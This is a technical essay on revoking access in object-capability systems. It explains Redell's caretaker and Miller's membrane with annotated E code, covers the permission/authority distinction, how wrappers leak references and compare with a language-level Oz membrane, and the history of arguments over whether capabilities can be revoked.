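# Caretakers and membranes: revoking access in object-capability programs

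## Object references as permissions, and what it means to withdraw one

Object-capability programming is a style of secure programming in which a reference to an object is also the permission to use it. Only code that holds the reference can call the object, and there is no separate table of users and rights. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper on operating systems by Dennis and Van Horn, and programmers have since used it in languages, processors and network protocols. Because the reference is the permission, withdrawing permission is awkward, and programmers have two patterns for doing it. A caretaker is a go-between that a program hands out in place of one object. A membrane puts a go-between on every reference that crosses a boundary.

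Systems built on the idea now include HardenedJS (a restricted form of JavaScript), the seL4 operating-system kernel, the CHERI processor designs and the OCapN network protocol. Karp (2026), in *Comparing capability systems*, collected these and many others from fellow specialists on a mailing list for a working group that is drafting a specification for delegation to and between AI agents.

Most operating systems instead keep a list, for each file, of which users may do what to it, and run each program with all the rights of the user who started it. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), compare two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell gives the copying program two strings. The program must open the files itself, and because the user could have named any file, it needs the user's rights over the whole file system. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`,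 the shell opens the two files and passes the program two open file descriptors, which are all the access the job requires. (On today's systems `cat` still runs with the user's full rights, though it doesn't need them.) An object-capability system passes programs open files instead of names.

Passing a program a file's name instead of a reference to the file has caused real losses. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) recounts Norm Hardy's story of a time-sharing company whose FORTRAN compiler had the right to write to the billing file. A customer gave the compiler that file's name as the destination for his output. The system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records. If the compiler had used references, the operators would have supplied one for the billing file and the customer would have supplied one for the output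 file. The customer would have had no reference to the billing file, so he could not have sent his output there.

### How access spreads

The literature gives objects human names, and Alice, Bob and Carol are three objects in a running program. Each is a combination of code and state, where the state is a collection of references to other objects. Objects affect one another only by sending messages along references. Suppose that Alice holds references to both Bob and Carol, while Bob has none to Carol. Alice then runs

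    bob.foo(carol)

which sends Bob the message `foo` with a copy of her reference to Carol as its argument. Bob does not receive the word "carol", which is only Alice's private label. He receives the reference itself. He can store it and call Carol whenever he likes, with no further help from Alice, and he can pass it on to a fourth object, Ted, provided that he can already reach Ted. In Miller and Shapiro's phrase, Alice has given Bob "unconditional, full, and perpetual access" to Carol.

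Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), lists four ways an object, Bob, can come to hold a reference to another object, Carol. Bob may have had the reference when the system started, created Carol himself, or received the reference from his creator when he was created. Otherwise, Bob gets it only if Alice, an object that can reach both of them, sends it to him. New access to an existing object therefore always comes from existing access, or as Miller puts it, "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of objects with no reference between them can never acquire one, because no object can introduce them. Ordinary programming languages use the same reasoning when they reclaim memory. The runtime can safely delete an object that no reference leads to, because the program can never reach it again.

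The rule holds only if the language closes every other route, and Miller and Shapiro name three that it must close:

- Forged pointers. C++ lets a programmer turn an integer into a pointer, so Bob could guess Carol's memory address and call her without an introduction.
- Access to another object's private state. With it, Bob could pull the reference to Carol out of Alice, whether or not she meant to share it.
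- Shared global state that programs can change. Java's static variables let one object leave a reference in a public place for another object to which it has no connection.

Joe-E repairs Java by restricting it, and requires static variables to be unassignable and to hold only data that can never change. *PermRust* (2025), a permission system for Rust, starts from much the same requirements: memory safety (which Rust's compiler already enforces), encapsulation, and limits on global variables. All of this concerns a program's open channels. Miller and Shapiro exclude covert and side channels, so the model and any guarantees built on it don't cover two objects that signal to each other through, for example, the timing of their work.

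### Permission and authority

Alice has *permission* to use Carol if she holds a reference to Carol. Permission covers only direct access, while *authority* includes every effect that a program can cause, directly or through other objects.

Miller and Shapiro use the Unix file `/etc/passwd` to explain the difference between permission and authority. Alice has permission to read the file and Bob does not, but Alice can also send Bob messages. If she sends him copies of the text, he has the authority to read it although he never gets permission. His authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions (Alice can read the file and talk to Bob) and her behaviour, since she could stop relaying the text at any time. An intermediary can also pass on less authority than it has. Habitat Chronicles gives the example of the Unix `passwd` command, which has permission to change the password file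 in any way or delete it, but gives a user who runs it only the authority to change a password.

This matters for revocation because permissions are easy to inspect and authority is not. The permissions of the moment form a graph, and anyone who can see the graph can read them off. What Bob will eventually be able to bring about depends on the behaviour of every object along the way, and Miller classes that as intractable to compute. He bounds it from above instead. Let *EA*, eventual authority, be the set of pairs such as Bob→Carol in which one object will at some time be able to affect the other. Let *TA* be the set of pairs that the graph alone leaves open, on the assumption that any object might pass on anything it has. Let *BA* be the set that remains once the analyst takes into account the known code of a few trusted objects. Then

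EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

and a pair that is missing from either of the larger sets is certainly missing from EA. TA is easy to compute, but it is too pessimistic to be of use here. A go-between that holds a reference to Carol might, for all the graph can show, hand that reference straight to Bob. Every revocation pattern relies on a go-between that does no such thing, so the case for its safety has to rest on BA, which means on reading the code. *Reasoning about External Calls* (2025) belongs to this line of work: it treats object references as capabilities and reasons about the limited effects of a call from trusted code to code that nobody has examined.

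### References and data

Miller and Shapiro describe access to numbers and strings as limited by knowledge, and access to other objects as limited by permission. If Alice can work out which integer she wants, whether it is 3 or somebody's private key, she can have it without an introduction. Once Bob has learned a number, nobody can make him unlearn it. A comment in Miller's membrane code explains that data passes through without a wrapper because it is "irrevocable knowledge". If Carol is a file that Bob has already read, he still has the text after his access to her is withdrawn.

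In most capability systems, the kernel or the language runtime keeps references separate from data, so permission to send text does not include permission to send access. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) shows why this separation matters by examining a 1984 argument by Boebert. In his example, a program with low clearance writes its own write-capability into a memory segment and a program with high clearance reads it, after which secrets can flow downward. The attack works only if programs can store capabilities wherever they can store data, as they can in Amoeba, where capabilities are strings of bits.

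References also become bits when they travel between machines that do not trust each other. In E, the language of Miller's thesis, the machine that hosts Carol generates a large random number to represent her. Miller calls this a Swiss number, after the bank accounts. Anyone who knows the number and can find the host can call Carol. A program can print the number as part of a web-style address, and one person can read it to another over the telephone. A participant in Karp's discussion remarked that this gives up confinement, the ability to guarantee that access stays within a chosen group. Karp answered that certificates are no better, because a holder can share the certificate and its secret key together.

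### Why nobody can take a bare reference back

Suppose Alice sends `bob.foo(carol)` and then regrets it. Bob's copy of the reference to Carol is part of his private state, which is protected from Alice by the same rule that protects hers from him. Only Bob can discard the copy. Even the creator of the resource cannot remove it, as Miller and colleagues note. Carol has no general way to refuse Bob's calls while still answering Alice's, because a reference works for whoever holds it. Bob may also have passed a copy to Ted.

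Systems that check each access at a central point do not have this difficulty. An operating system with access control lists can revoke Bob's access by deleting his entry. *SADRA* (2026), a capability design for computers whose processors and other resources sit in separate pools, keeps delegations in trees held by controllers, which validate each request. To revoke access, a controller sets up a fence that makes all the dependent capabilities fail validation, then clears away the records. An object-capability language has no such checkpoint. A call to Carol is an ordinary method call, and any object that holds a reference to Carol can make it.

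Alice can keep the ability to revoke Bob's access to Carol if she sends him a go-between instead of a bare reference. The go-between forwards Bob's messages to Carol, and Alice keeps a switch that stops the forwarding, an arrangement that Redell described in 1974. After she uses the switch, Bob still has his reference to the go-between, but his messages no longer reach Carol. Ted loses his access at the same moment, because he could only get from Bob what Bob had. Alice has to plan for this beforehand, since a go-between that she creates later can't block a bare reference she has already sent. Chander, Dean and Mitchell concluded in 2001 that for capabilities of this kind "revocation is infeasible", which is true of bare references, as Miller and colleagues concede, but not of access through a go-between.

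### Three standards of cutoff

Saying that a revocation "cut Bob off" is ambiguous enough to make a sound mechanism look broken or a weak one look complete. In an invented example, Carol is a mail account, and Alice has given Bob access to Carol through a boundary that Alice can switch off. Before Alice switches it off, Bob reads forty messages, obtains from Carol a separate reference to one mail folder, shares his access with Ted, and tells Carol to send a newsletter to a thousand addresses. He also has a network connection that he got from someone else long ago.

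The *reference standard* requires every reference that anyone obtained through the boundary to stop working. Bob's next message to Carol must fail, as must Ted's and any message to the folder. A single go-between in front of Carol may not meet this standard, because if Carol handed Bob the folder's bare reference, switching off the go-between does not affect it. A one-step cutoff is a single revocation that meets the standard. Between machines, the order to revoke is itself a message and may not arrive. Losing a message that would grant access is safe because it leaves too little access, but a lost order to revoke "fails unsafe", in Miller's words, because Bob keeps access he should no longer have.

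Under the stricter *authority standard*, the client must lose all its authority. Bob still has his network connection, and if one of the forty messages contained a password, he can use that too. Alice can do little about the connection. Miller and Shapiro observe that she can give Bob revocable access and later revoke it, but that she cannot strip him of rights he had before they met, "for that would violate Bob's security!" She has far more control if she creates Bob herself. In their example, a customer accepts only code from a manufacturer she does not trust, creates the running object on her own side, and supplies every reference it starts with. If all of those references are revocable and she revokes them, the object can keep computing, but it cannot act on anything outside itself unless somebody sends it a new reference. Revocation alone cannot meet this standard for a client that already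 had rights of its own.

Revocation meets the *activity standard* when it stops everything the client started. Carol accepted the newsletter order while Bob's access was valid, and she carries it out with her own references to the mail system. Switching off the boundary blocks Bob's next message but doesn't affect one that Carol has already received. The mailing can be stopped only if Carol's code includes a way to cancel it, and even then, mail already sent can't be recalled.

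Meeting one of the three standards, even a demanding one, does not guarantee meeting the others. If Alice could destroy Bob, for example, he would have no authority left, but Ted would still be reading the mail and Carol would still be sending the newsletter.

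## The caretaker in E: one revocable forwarder

The name "caretaker" comes from Redell's doctoral thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974). Redell wanted programs to be free both to pass access on and to withdraw it later. He worked through the known methods on a hypothetical machine that combined features of HYDRA, CAL-TSS, Multics and other systems of the period.

None of the direct methods satisfied him. Suppose program A has given program B a capability for an object X. A could search B's memory and weaken every copy, but only if A controls B completely and B stops running during the search, since otherwise the copies are "moving targets". The search would also miss copies that B had already sent elsewhere. The system could forbid copying, but then B could not pass the capability as a parameter to another program. The owner of X could change X's internal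 identifier, but that would invalidate every capability for X, including those held by programs the owner still trusts.

In Redell's version, the caretaker is a third program, C, that A places between B and X. A gives C the capability for X and gives B only the right to call C. If A comes to trust B less, A replaces C's capability with a weaker one. Redell presented this as a standard "escape hatch" rather than his own invention, and he listed its drawbacks. Every access requires an extra call, which may be far slower than the access itself if X is a piece of memory. B also has to use different instructions, because it holds a capability for a program instead of a piece of memory. Redell thought the caretaker "merely a framework", since it doesn't specify how C decides which requests to allow. He suggested one caretaker per client, because a caretaker serving several clients with different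 rights would have to tell them apart and duplicate the system's protection machinery.

He preferred to build the forwarding into the system. In his scheme, a small memory segment holds the capability for X, and B receives an "indirect" capability. The system follows this capability whenever B uses it but does not let B read it. B can add its own link before passing access to D, and either A or B can then cut D off.

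### The E code

Miller and Shapiro turned the caretaker into a few lines of E. Without their type declarations, and with the simpler calling syntax of Miller's thesis, the code is:

    def makeCaretaker(var target) {
        def caretaker {
            match [verb, args] { E.call(target, verb, args) }
        }
        def revoker {
            to revoke() { target := null }
        }
        return [caretaker, revoker]
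    }

`makeCaretaker` takes the object to be protected as its argument, `target`. `target` is marked with `var` so that it can be reassigned, since variables in E otherwise keep their first value. The function defines two objects, `caretaker` and `revoker`, and returns them as a pair. Both are defined inside the function, so they share the `target` variable, which no code outside the function can reach. Each call creates a new variable, so each grant can be revoked separately.

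E objects normally list their methods in clauses that begin with `to`. The caretaker has only a `match` clause, which catches any message that fits no `to` method. If Bob sends it `add(3)`, E sets `verb` to the text "add" and `args` to the list `[3]`. `E.call` then sends the same message to the object `target` holds at that moment, and Bob receives the answer. The same code therefore works for a file, a mail account or a printer. This removes Redell's worry about the changed interface, because Bob calls the caretaker as he would call Carol.

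The pattern works only in a system where programs reach objects through messages and a go-between can forward any message without knowing in advance what it means. Oliveira (2025), in *Capsicum revocable (proxy) file descriptors*, told other FreeBSD developers that the forwarder is the standard way to revoke a capability but that Capsicum, FreeBSD's capability system, "can't quite do that". He asked what they would want from a new type of file descriptor that only forwarded requests. The delay from the extra call has been easier to reduce. Miller and colleagues report that the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS cache the result of following a chain of forwarders, so most calls go through quickly.

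To grant access, Alice writes:

    def [carol2, carol2Revoker] := makeCaretaker(carol)
    bob.foo(carol2)

She keeps `carol` and `carol2Revoker`, and Bob gets only `carol2`. He cannot reach the revoker through the caretaker, because neither object holds a reference to the other. They share only the hidden variable.

Making `revoke` a method of the caretaker would avoid a separate revoker object, but then anyone with access, including Bob and Ted, could end it for everybody. The caretaker would also intercept any message named `revoke` that Bob meant for Carol, since E checks an object's own methods before its `match` clause. Keeping the revoker separate also lets Alice give it to a supervisor, who can then end Bob's access without being able to use Carol.

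In his thesis, Miller replaces the revoker with a gate that has two methods, `enable` and `disable`. The gate controls a boolean, and the caretaker forwards messages only while it is true. Alice can thus suspend Bob's access and restore it later without sending him anything new. Keeping the gate separate from the caretaker matters more here, because Bob could restore his own access if he held the gate. The revoker sets `target` to null, which removes the caretaker's reference to Carol, so the runtime can reclaim her memory once nothing else refers to her. Disabling the gate leaves that reference inside the caretaker, and only the boolean blocks its use. In a distributed system, a revocation may arrive between the check and the forwarding.

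### A grant and its withdrawal

Suppose that Carol is a directory of files and Bob stores the caretaker under his own name for it, `dir`. His calls, with Alice's revocation between them, run as follows:

    dir.has("budget.txt")      # true
    dir.size("budget.txt")     # 2048

    carol2Revoker.revoke()     # Alice

    dir.size("budget.txt")     # fails

In the first two calls, `target` holds Carol, so Carol receives and answers `has` and then `size`. Alice's call sets `target` to null. Bob's third call runs the same line of the caretaker's code, but that line now sends `size` to null, which has no such method. Carol never receives the message. Alice's calls to Carol still work because they do not pass through the caretaker.

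Alice did not need Bob's help to revoke the access, or even a way to reach him. In the mailing list exchange *Delegation technologies* (Karp and Rice, 2026), Karp argues that delegating access requires communicating with the delegate but revoking it does not. Rice raises the case in which Alice herself is out of contact, and suggests a dead man's switch that revokes the access when she disappears.

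If Bob has given his access to Ted, Ted's calls depend on the same `target` and fail as well. Alice doesn't need to know that Ted exists. Bob could instead have wrapped `dir` in his own caretaker and given that to Ted, as in Redell's chain of links. Bob could then cut off Ted and keep his own access, while Alice's revocation would still stop both. If Alice gives `carol2` to both Bob and Dave, she can only revoke their access together. To revoke it separately, she has to call `makeCaretaker` twice and give each of them a different caretaker.

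### What the caretaker lets through

The caretaker passes Bob's arguments to Carol, and Carol's answers to Bob, without examining either. This does not matter for `has` and `size`, which return only data. But a directory usually has a method for opening files, and that method returns an object:

    def file := dir.open("budget.txt")

    carol2Revoker.revoke()     # Alice

    dir.open("budget.txt")     # fails
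    file.write("new text")     # still works

Bob's `file` is a direct reference to the file object. His messages to it do not go through the caretaker, so the value of `target` has no effect on them. If he opened fifty files before the revocation, he still has all fifty and can pass them to Ted.

The consequences are worse if each file has a `parent` method that returns the directory containing it. After the revocation, Bob can call `file.parent()` and get a direct reference to Carol, which gives him access to the whole directory again. Alice cannot revoke this reference.

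Miller and Shapiro concede this weakness in a footnote, where they say that their simple caretaker depends on Alice's assumption that Carol will not give her clients direct access to herself. Miller repeats the concession in the main text of his thesis, writing that Alice can protect herself against Bob, "but only by relying on aspects of Carol's behavior". Both passages mention Carol giving away a reference to herself. If she returns a file instead, that does not contradict their claim, because Bob still loses access to Carol. However, the caretaker fails the reference standard, since Bob obtained the file through the boundary and can keep using it.

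Carol doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen. Many ordinary objects have methods that return the object itself so that programmers can chain calls, and a single call to such a method gives Bob the bare reference. Bob can also receive it as an argument, for example if he asks the directory to notify one of his objects whenever a file changes and the notification includes a reference to the directory.

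Alice can avoid the leak by using caretakers only for objects that return nothing but data. She can also write a caretaker for directories whose `open` method wraps each file in its own caretaker before returning it to Bob. She would then have to do the same for every other method that returns an object, and for any objects the files return. A membrane does this wrapping automatically.

### Whether capability systems can revoke at all

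Nearly thirty years after Redell's thesis, researchers were still writing that capability systems could not revoke access, even though a system called CAP-III had implemented his method. *A State-Transition Model of Trust Management and Access Control* (Chander, Mitchell and Dean, 2001) compared capabilities with access control lists, concluded that revoking capabilities was infeasible, and favoured trust management as a compromise between the two.

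Miller and Shapiro reply that Redell's caretaker proves by example that revocation is possible, and that, as far as they knew, nobody who called it impossible had pointed to a flaw in the caretaker. They trace the disagreement to the difference between permission and authority. If we look only at permissions, Alice revoked nothing, because Bob never had permission to use Carol and still has permission to use `carol2`. But he no longer has authority over Carol.

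Another explanation, from *Capability Myths Demolished*, is that people often think of capabilities as keys to locked doors. A door can't hold a key, so nobody can build a go-between out of doors and keys, and a copied key keeps working. Revocation is therefore impossible in that model. Miller and colleagues argue that the "references" Chander, Mitchell and Dean analysed were actually keys, because their model lets any holder pass a capability to anyone. In an object-capability system, the object Bob holds a reference to can hold references of its own, and the caretaker depends on this.

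Miller and Shapiro are right on the question as Chander and colleagues put it, since one working example refutes a claim of infeasibility. But the example works only if Carol doesn't leak. Redell, whose thesis supplies the proof, thought the caretaker was incomplete and wanted the system itself to handle revocation. More recent writers take revocation for granted. White (2025), writing about capabilities for cloud computing, simply says that whoever delegates a capability stays in control and can revoke the delegation later.

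Karger and Herbert raised a different problem in 1984 that the caretaker does not solve. They wrote that a security officer investigating an incident needs to know who has access to the compromised object, and they proposed giving the officer a list of everyone with permission to use it. Miller and Shapiro point out that Bob would not be on the list for Carol, because he reaches her only through the caretaker. By limiting Bob's access, as she should, Alice has "inadvertently thwarted" the officer. Miller and Shapiro conclude that permission lists are a poor guide to access even when everyone follows good practice.

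That criticism of the lists is fair, but it doesn't give the officer an answer. The table shows what the officer could read from the permissions at each point in the example, counting the shared variable as part of the caretaker.

| Moment | Who holds Carol | Who holds `carol2` | Can Bob use Carol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has granted access | Alice, the caretaker | Alice, Bob | Yes |
| Bob has passed it to Ted | Alice, the caretaker | Alice, Bob, Ted | Yes |
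| Alice has revoked (`target` set to null) | Alice | Alice, Bob, Ted | No |
| Alice has revoked (gate disabled) | Alice, the caretaker | Alice, Bob, Ted | No |

Bob is never listed as a holder of Carol, even while he is using her. He is listed as a holder of `carol2` both before and after he loses access, and no entry changes when Alice uses the gate to revoke that access.

To find out whether Bob can reach Carol, the officer has to recognise that `carol2` is a caretaker, read its code and check the current value of its variable. Alice can do this easily because she made the caretaker. An officer responsible for a whole system has to do it for caretakers that many other people wrote. Even Alice cannot tell from outside whether Ted is calling through a caretaker that Bob made or Bob is making the calls himself.

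Access control lists also fail to show indirect access. Miller and Shapiro describe a Unix process that runs with Alice's permissions and reads requests from a socket that Bob can write to. The process uses Carol on Bob's behalf, even though Carol's access list does not mention him.

Gligor's *Review and Revocation of Access Privileges Distributed Through Capabilities* proposed that the operating system record how each capability spreads. The system would store this record in the memory of the programs that copy capabilities, where those programs could not reach it, and use it to review and revoke access. In the example, the record would show `carol2` passing from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Ted, but the officer would still have to know that `carol2` leads to Carol.

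## The membrane in E: wrapping every reference that crosses

A membrane wraps whatever objects Carol's methods return, using one piece of generic code that doesn't have to be tailored to those methods. It starts as a single wrapper around Carol and creates another whenever a reference crosses between Bob's side and hers. The same switch controls all the wrappers.

Miller printed the code in his 2006 thesis and credits the example to Marc Stiegler, whom he calls E's most prolific user. Miller wrote in a comment on ezyang's blog post *What is a membrane?* that he coined the term, but that the concept goes back at least to a 1989 report on KeySAFE, a security design for the KeyKOS operating system.

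KeyKOS already had a mechanism closely related to the membrane, which Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues describe in *Security in KeyKOS* (1986). Capabilities in KeyKOS are called keys, and a node is a block of sixteen slots that hold keys. A program with a "fetch key" to a node could read the slots but not change them. However, if one slot held a full-strength key to another node, the program could fetch that key and use it to change the second node, which is another form of the directory leak. The designers therefore added the "sense key", which weakens any key fetched through it, so the restriction applies to the whole tree of nodes below. A membrane extends revocation in the same way, and any program can create one without help from the kernel.

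### One function for both directions

With two variables renamed, Miller's code is:

    def makeMembrane(target) {
        var enabled := true
        def wrap(obj) {
            if (Ref.isData(obj)) { return obj }
            def wrapper {
                match [verb, args] {
                    if (enabled) {
                        def wrappedArgs := map(wrap, args)
                        wrap(E.call(obj, verb, wrappedArgs))
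                    } else { throw("disabled") }
                }
            }
            return wrapper
        }
        def gate {
            to enable() { enabled := true }
            to disable() { enabled := false }
        }
        return [wrap(target), gate]
    }

The inner function `wrap` returns data, such as a number or a string, unchanged. If it receives a reference to an object, it creates a wrapper for that object and returns the wrapper instead.

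Each wrapper is a caretaker that also applies `wrap` to every argument before forwarding a message and to the answer before returning it. When Bob calls Carol, references to Bob's objects go in as arguments, and a reference to one of Carol's objects comes out as the answer. When Carol calls one of Bob's objects, the directions are reversed. The code does not need to track which side is which, because it wraps references the same way in both directions.

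The whole membrane shares one `enabled` variable. Each call to `wrap` creates a new wrapper, but every wrapper reads that variable each time it is used. Alice can therefore switch off every wrapper with a single assignment, however many there are, without keeping a list of what Bob has obtained.

The rules for how access spreads explain why wrapping every reference that crosses is enough. Suppose the wrapper around Carol is at first the only link between the two sides. Creating objects or exchanging messages on Bob's side only spreads references that his side already holds. A message to Carol's side has to go through a wrapper, which replaces every reference in the message and in the answer. None of these steps can put a bare reference on the wrong side. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) later gave the pattern a machine-checked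 specification.

The argument holds only if every reference crosses as an argument or an answer, but errors can cross too. If Carol's method throws an error while handling Bob's call, the error reaches Bob without passing through `wrap`, because the code has no clause to catch it. In a language where an error can carry a reference to an object, Bob would receive that reference unwrapped, so the membrane has to wrap errors as well.

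### The directory again

Alice now grants access with:

    def [carol2, carol2Gate] := makeMembrane(carol)
    bob.foo(carol2)

As before, Bob stores what he receives as `dir`, and opens a file before Alice revokes his access:

    def file := dir.open("budget.txt")
    file.size()                  # 2048

    carol2Gate.disable()         # Alice

    dir.open("budget.txt")       # fails
    file.write("new text")       # fails

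When Bob calls `open`, the wrapper passes the text "budget.txt" through unchanged and sends the message to Carol. She returns the real file object. The wrapper applies `wrap` to it, and Bob receives a new wrapper whose `obj` is the file. His call to `size` goes through this second wrapper and returns a number. After Alice calls `disable`, `enabled` is false for both wrappers, so any call to either one throws an error and never reaches Carol or the file.

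Bob can no longer use the `parent` method to reach the bare directory, because the file's wrapper replaces the reference to Carol with another wrapper. Methods that return their own object are harmless for the same reason, so Alice no longer has to trust Carol not to return a direct reference to herself.

A call that started before revocation still runs to the end, because each wrapper checks `enabled` only once, before it forwards the message. Bob still gets the answer, which he can read if it is data. If it is an object, he gets a wrapper that refuses every message. The membrane thus fixes the caretaker's failure under the reference standard but does no better under the activity standard.

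### When the client passes in an object

So far, Bob has sent Carol only text. Suppose that the directory also has a method `onChange`, which takes an object and notifies it whenever a file changes. Bob writes:

    def listener {
        to changed(file) { ... }
    }
    dir.onChange(listener)

If a membrane wrapped answers but not arguments, Carol would receive a direct reference to `listener`. The next time the budget changed, she would call `listener.changed(file)` with the real file, as `onChange` requires. No wrapper would intercept the file, so Bob would then hold a direct reference to it that Alice could not revoke.

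In Miller's code, `wrap` replaces `listener` with a wrapper before Carol sees it. When she calls `changed` on the wrapper, `wrap` also replaces the file, so Bob's listener receives a wrapper for the file that Alice's switch controls. Even if Carol is Bob's accomplice and he sends her an object solely to carry references back to him, everything she puts into it arrives wrapped.

The drawback is that revocation also cuts off Alice's side from Bob's objects. After `disable`, Carol still holds the wrapper for `listener`, but her calls to it throw the same error that Bob now gets. Later libraries behave the same way. The `makeRevocable` function, documented on the Haskell package archive Hackage, puts a membrane around a capability, and after revocation, calls across that membrane fail in both directions.

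This can break code on the owner's side that is unrelated to Bob. If Carol notifies her listeners in a loop without catching errors, the loop stops at Bob's listener, and those after it are not notified that the file has changed. Losing an object she relies on would be worse. If Bob had supplied a compression routine and Carol had stored her only copies of his files in compressed form, she could no longer decompress them after the revocation. The revoked membrane also blocks any message Carol sends through it telling Bob to save his work or release a lock.

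Alice can reduce the damage by having Carol drop Bob's objects before disabling the membrane, or by writing Carol's code to handle the failure of any object from outside. If Alice calls `enable` later, the listener works again along with everything else, since disabling the membrane discards nothing.

### When an object comes home

Suppose that Bob opens a file and then tells Carol to make it the default:

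    def file := dir.open("budget.txt")
    dir.setDefault(file)

The object that Bob passes back is the membrane's own wrapper for one of Carol's files. Miller's code wraps it again, as it would any other object, so Carol receives her own file inside two wrappers. If Bob later asks for the default file, it gets a third wrapper on its way out, and every further crossing adds another.

The extra layers do not leak anything, but they make the membrane hard to use. Each layer checks the switch and wraps the arguments again. Carol also can't recognise the file, because the object she gets from Bob doesn't match any of the files in her directory. Once Alice calls `disable` to end Bob's access, Carol can no longer read her own default file through the reference she stored, because that reference goes through two disabled wrappers.

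The remedy is to remove the wrapper when an object returns to the side it came from, so that Carol gets the original file. This wrapping on the way out and unwrapping on the way back "is precisely what a membrane is", ezyang writes. The post traces membranes to the figure in Miller's thesis, but the code there has no unwrapping step. Miller claims only that the code has the necessary security properties and admits that it is "not yet practically efficient".

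Unwrapping is safe, as ezyang points out, because only objects on the file's own side receive the bare reference. The membrane is there to keep bare references from reaching the other side, so it must check this each time it unwraps. It has to recognise its own wrappers and identify which side each wrapped object belongs to, and it must not remove another membrane's wrapper.

Unwrapping changes what survives a revocation. Suppose an indexing program on Alice's side has never had access to the budget file, and Bob passes it `file` through the membrane. With unwrapping, the indexer gets the real file and keeps it after Alice cuts Bob off. In Miller's code, it gets a double wrapper and loses the file when Bob does. Unwrapping is still the better choice for most purposes, since the alternative takes Carol's own files away from her. But it treats everyone on Alice's side as equally entitled to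 her objects. If Alice wants to keep the budget file from the indexer, she needs a second boundary between the two.

A practical membrane also has to give the same object the same wrapper every time. In Miller's code, two calls to `dir.open("budget.txt")` produce two different wrappers, even if Carol returns the same file object both times. Removing a callback also fails. If Bob asks Carol to remove his listener, she receives a new wrapper that does not match the one she stored, so the listener stays registered. *Transparent Object Proxies for JavaScript* (2015) calls a membrane "identity preserving" if no object behind it has more than one wrapper. Programmers usually achieve this with a table that maps each object to its wrapper.

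### What stays connected

Miller writes that a membrane can separate Bob and Carol "even if they both strive to remain connected". This is true only if the membrane was their only connection. In *Capability confinement by membranes*, Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy (2005) include this condition in their description of the pattern, stating that the two groups of objects have no members in common and that no object in the client group has direct access to the owner's group. If the condition is not met at the start, adding a membrane does not correct that.

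The simplest exception is a reference that Bob held before Alice set up the membrane. If he already had the bare budget file, `disable` does not revoke that reference. *Transaction-based Sandboxing for JavaScript* (2016) makes the same point when it states that no *new* direct references become available once the membrane is in place (italics in the original). `disable` also leaves Alice's own programs unaffected, as it should, so a backup program on her side that holds the bare directory keeps working.

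Revocation is harder when clients can help each other. Suppose Alice gives Bob and Dave separate membranes around the same directory, so she can revoke their access separately, and Bob and Dave can send each other messages. Dave can send Bob his own wrapper for the directory. This reference crosses no membrane, because Bob and Dave are both on the client side. After Alice disables Bob's membrane, he can still use the directory through Dave's wrapper until she disables Dave's membrane too. Even if Dave keeps the wrapper to himself, he can read files for Bob and send him the text.

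An object that both sides can reach directly defeats the membrane. If Carol and Bob both hold unwrapped references to a shared table, Carol can put a file in it and Bob can take the file out without the file passing through a wrapper. A global variable that programs can change would let any two objects do the same.

Alice can rule out such connections by creating the client herself from a supplier's code and making sure that no references come with it. Miller shows how she can do this without reading the code. The supplier packages the code in a "factory", an object with a stamp that only one trusted function can apply. Alice accepts only stamped factories, which contain code and other data but no references. If she then gives the new object only wrappers from one membrane, all its routes to the outside initially go through that membrane.

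A client can also create its own membrane. In Miller's example, a program called Q holds a function, supplied by its creator Cassie, that writes to a channel. Q builds a component that may have bugs and gives it the function through a new membrane. Q can later revoke the component's access while keeping the function. This works even if Cassie doesn't know about the membrane and Q doesn't know how her function restricts what Q can do.

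### A membrane built into the language

Jaradin and colleagues proposed a different kind of membrane in March 2005. They worked at the Université catholique de Louvain, where Van Roy's group was developing a secure version of the programming language Oz. They knew of the wrapper pattern from the E mailing list, where Miller had described it in 2003, but they reported that nobody had yet published a detailed design or an implementation. Miller's thesis followed a year later.

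In their proposal, a membrane is a context in which code runs, together with a set of values that code in that context may use. The values in question are unforgeable ones, such as references to procedures. A program can use a value only if the value is both within the program's scope and in the current membrane's set. Three new instructions control this:

- `NewMembrane` creates a membrane with an empty set and returns tokens that identify it and permit the other two operations.
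- `Export` adds a value to another membrane's set. The program must hold that membrane's export token, and both the token and the value must be in the current set.
- `Exec` runs a procedure inside another membrane, and requires that membrane's execution token.

A wrapper membrane acts when a reference crosses a boundary, whereas the Oz membrane acts when a program tries to use a value. The Oz membrane can therefore stop references that arrive by a route nobody foresaw. If Bob's code runs in an Oz membrane and Dave sends him a bare reference to the directory, Bob can name the directory and pass the reference on, but he can't use it unless somebody exports it to his membrane. A library can't do this because it can't control calls that don't go through its wrappers. Jaradin and colleagues also expected proofs to become simpler. A new membrane is closed by default and only `Export` opens it,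 so an analyst can look for exports instead of tracing every path a reference might take.

But the proposal does not replace the membrane in E for revocation. None of its formal rules removes a value from a membrane's set, so an export is permanent. Alice would still have to export a caretaker to give Bob access that she can withdraw. The new construct could even interfere with revocation. Jaradin and colleagues describe an attacker who arranges for code to run in a membrane where the revoker is unusable, so the attempt to revoke fails. They defend against this by exporting a special value only to membranes known to contain everything the operation needs. The program checks for this value before starting the operation.

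They also admit a more basic drawback. The Oz membrane separates naming an object from being able to use it, so the accident with the FORTRAN compiler can happen again. A customer who could name the billing file but not use it could still pass the reference to a compiler running where the file was usable. Wrappers avoid this problem because Bob's wrapper and the real file are different references, and a program that receives the wrapper gets only the access the wrapper gives. Jaradin and colleagues therefore recommend their membranes only as a fallback behind careful programming. They also found the instructions awkward, because a program has to export many values before it can do anything useful in a new membrane.

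Another difficulty with moving membranes into an operating system's kernel is that people disagree about what a membrane should revoke. Jonathan Shapiro, Miller's thesis adviser, addressed this in a mailing-list discussion of L4, a family of small kernels. He explained in *Some thoughts about map vs. copy vs. membranes* (2007) that people were using "membrane" both for the general method of revoking access through wrappers and for one particular policy. Under that policy, an object returned by a call depends on every capability that took part in the call. Miller's code has a looser rule. If Bob asks Alice's directory to make a new file from one that Dana lent him, the new file stays usable until Alice revokes his access, whatever Dana does. Under the stricter policy, the new file would also stop working if Dana revoked his access to the file she lent him.

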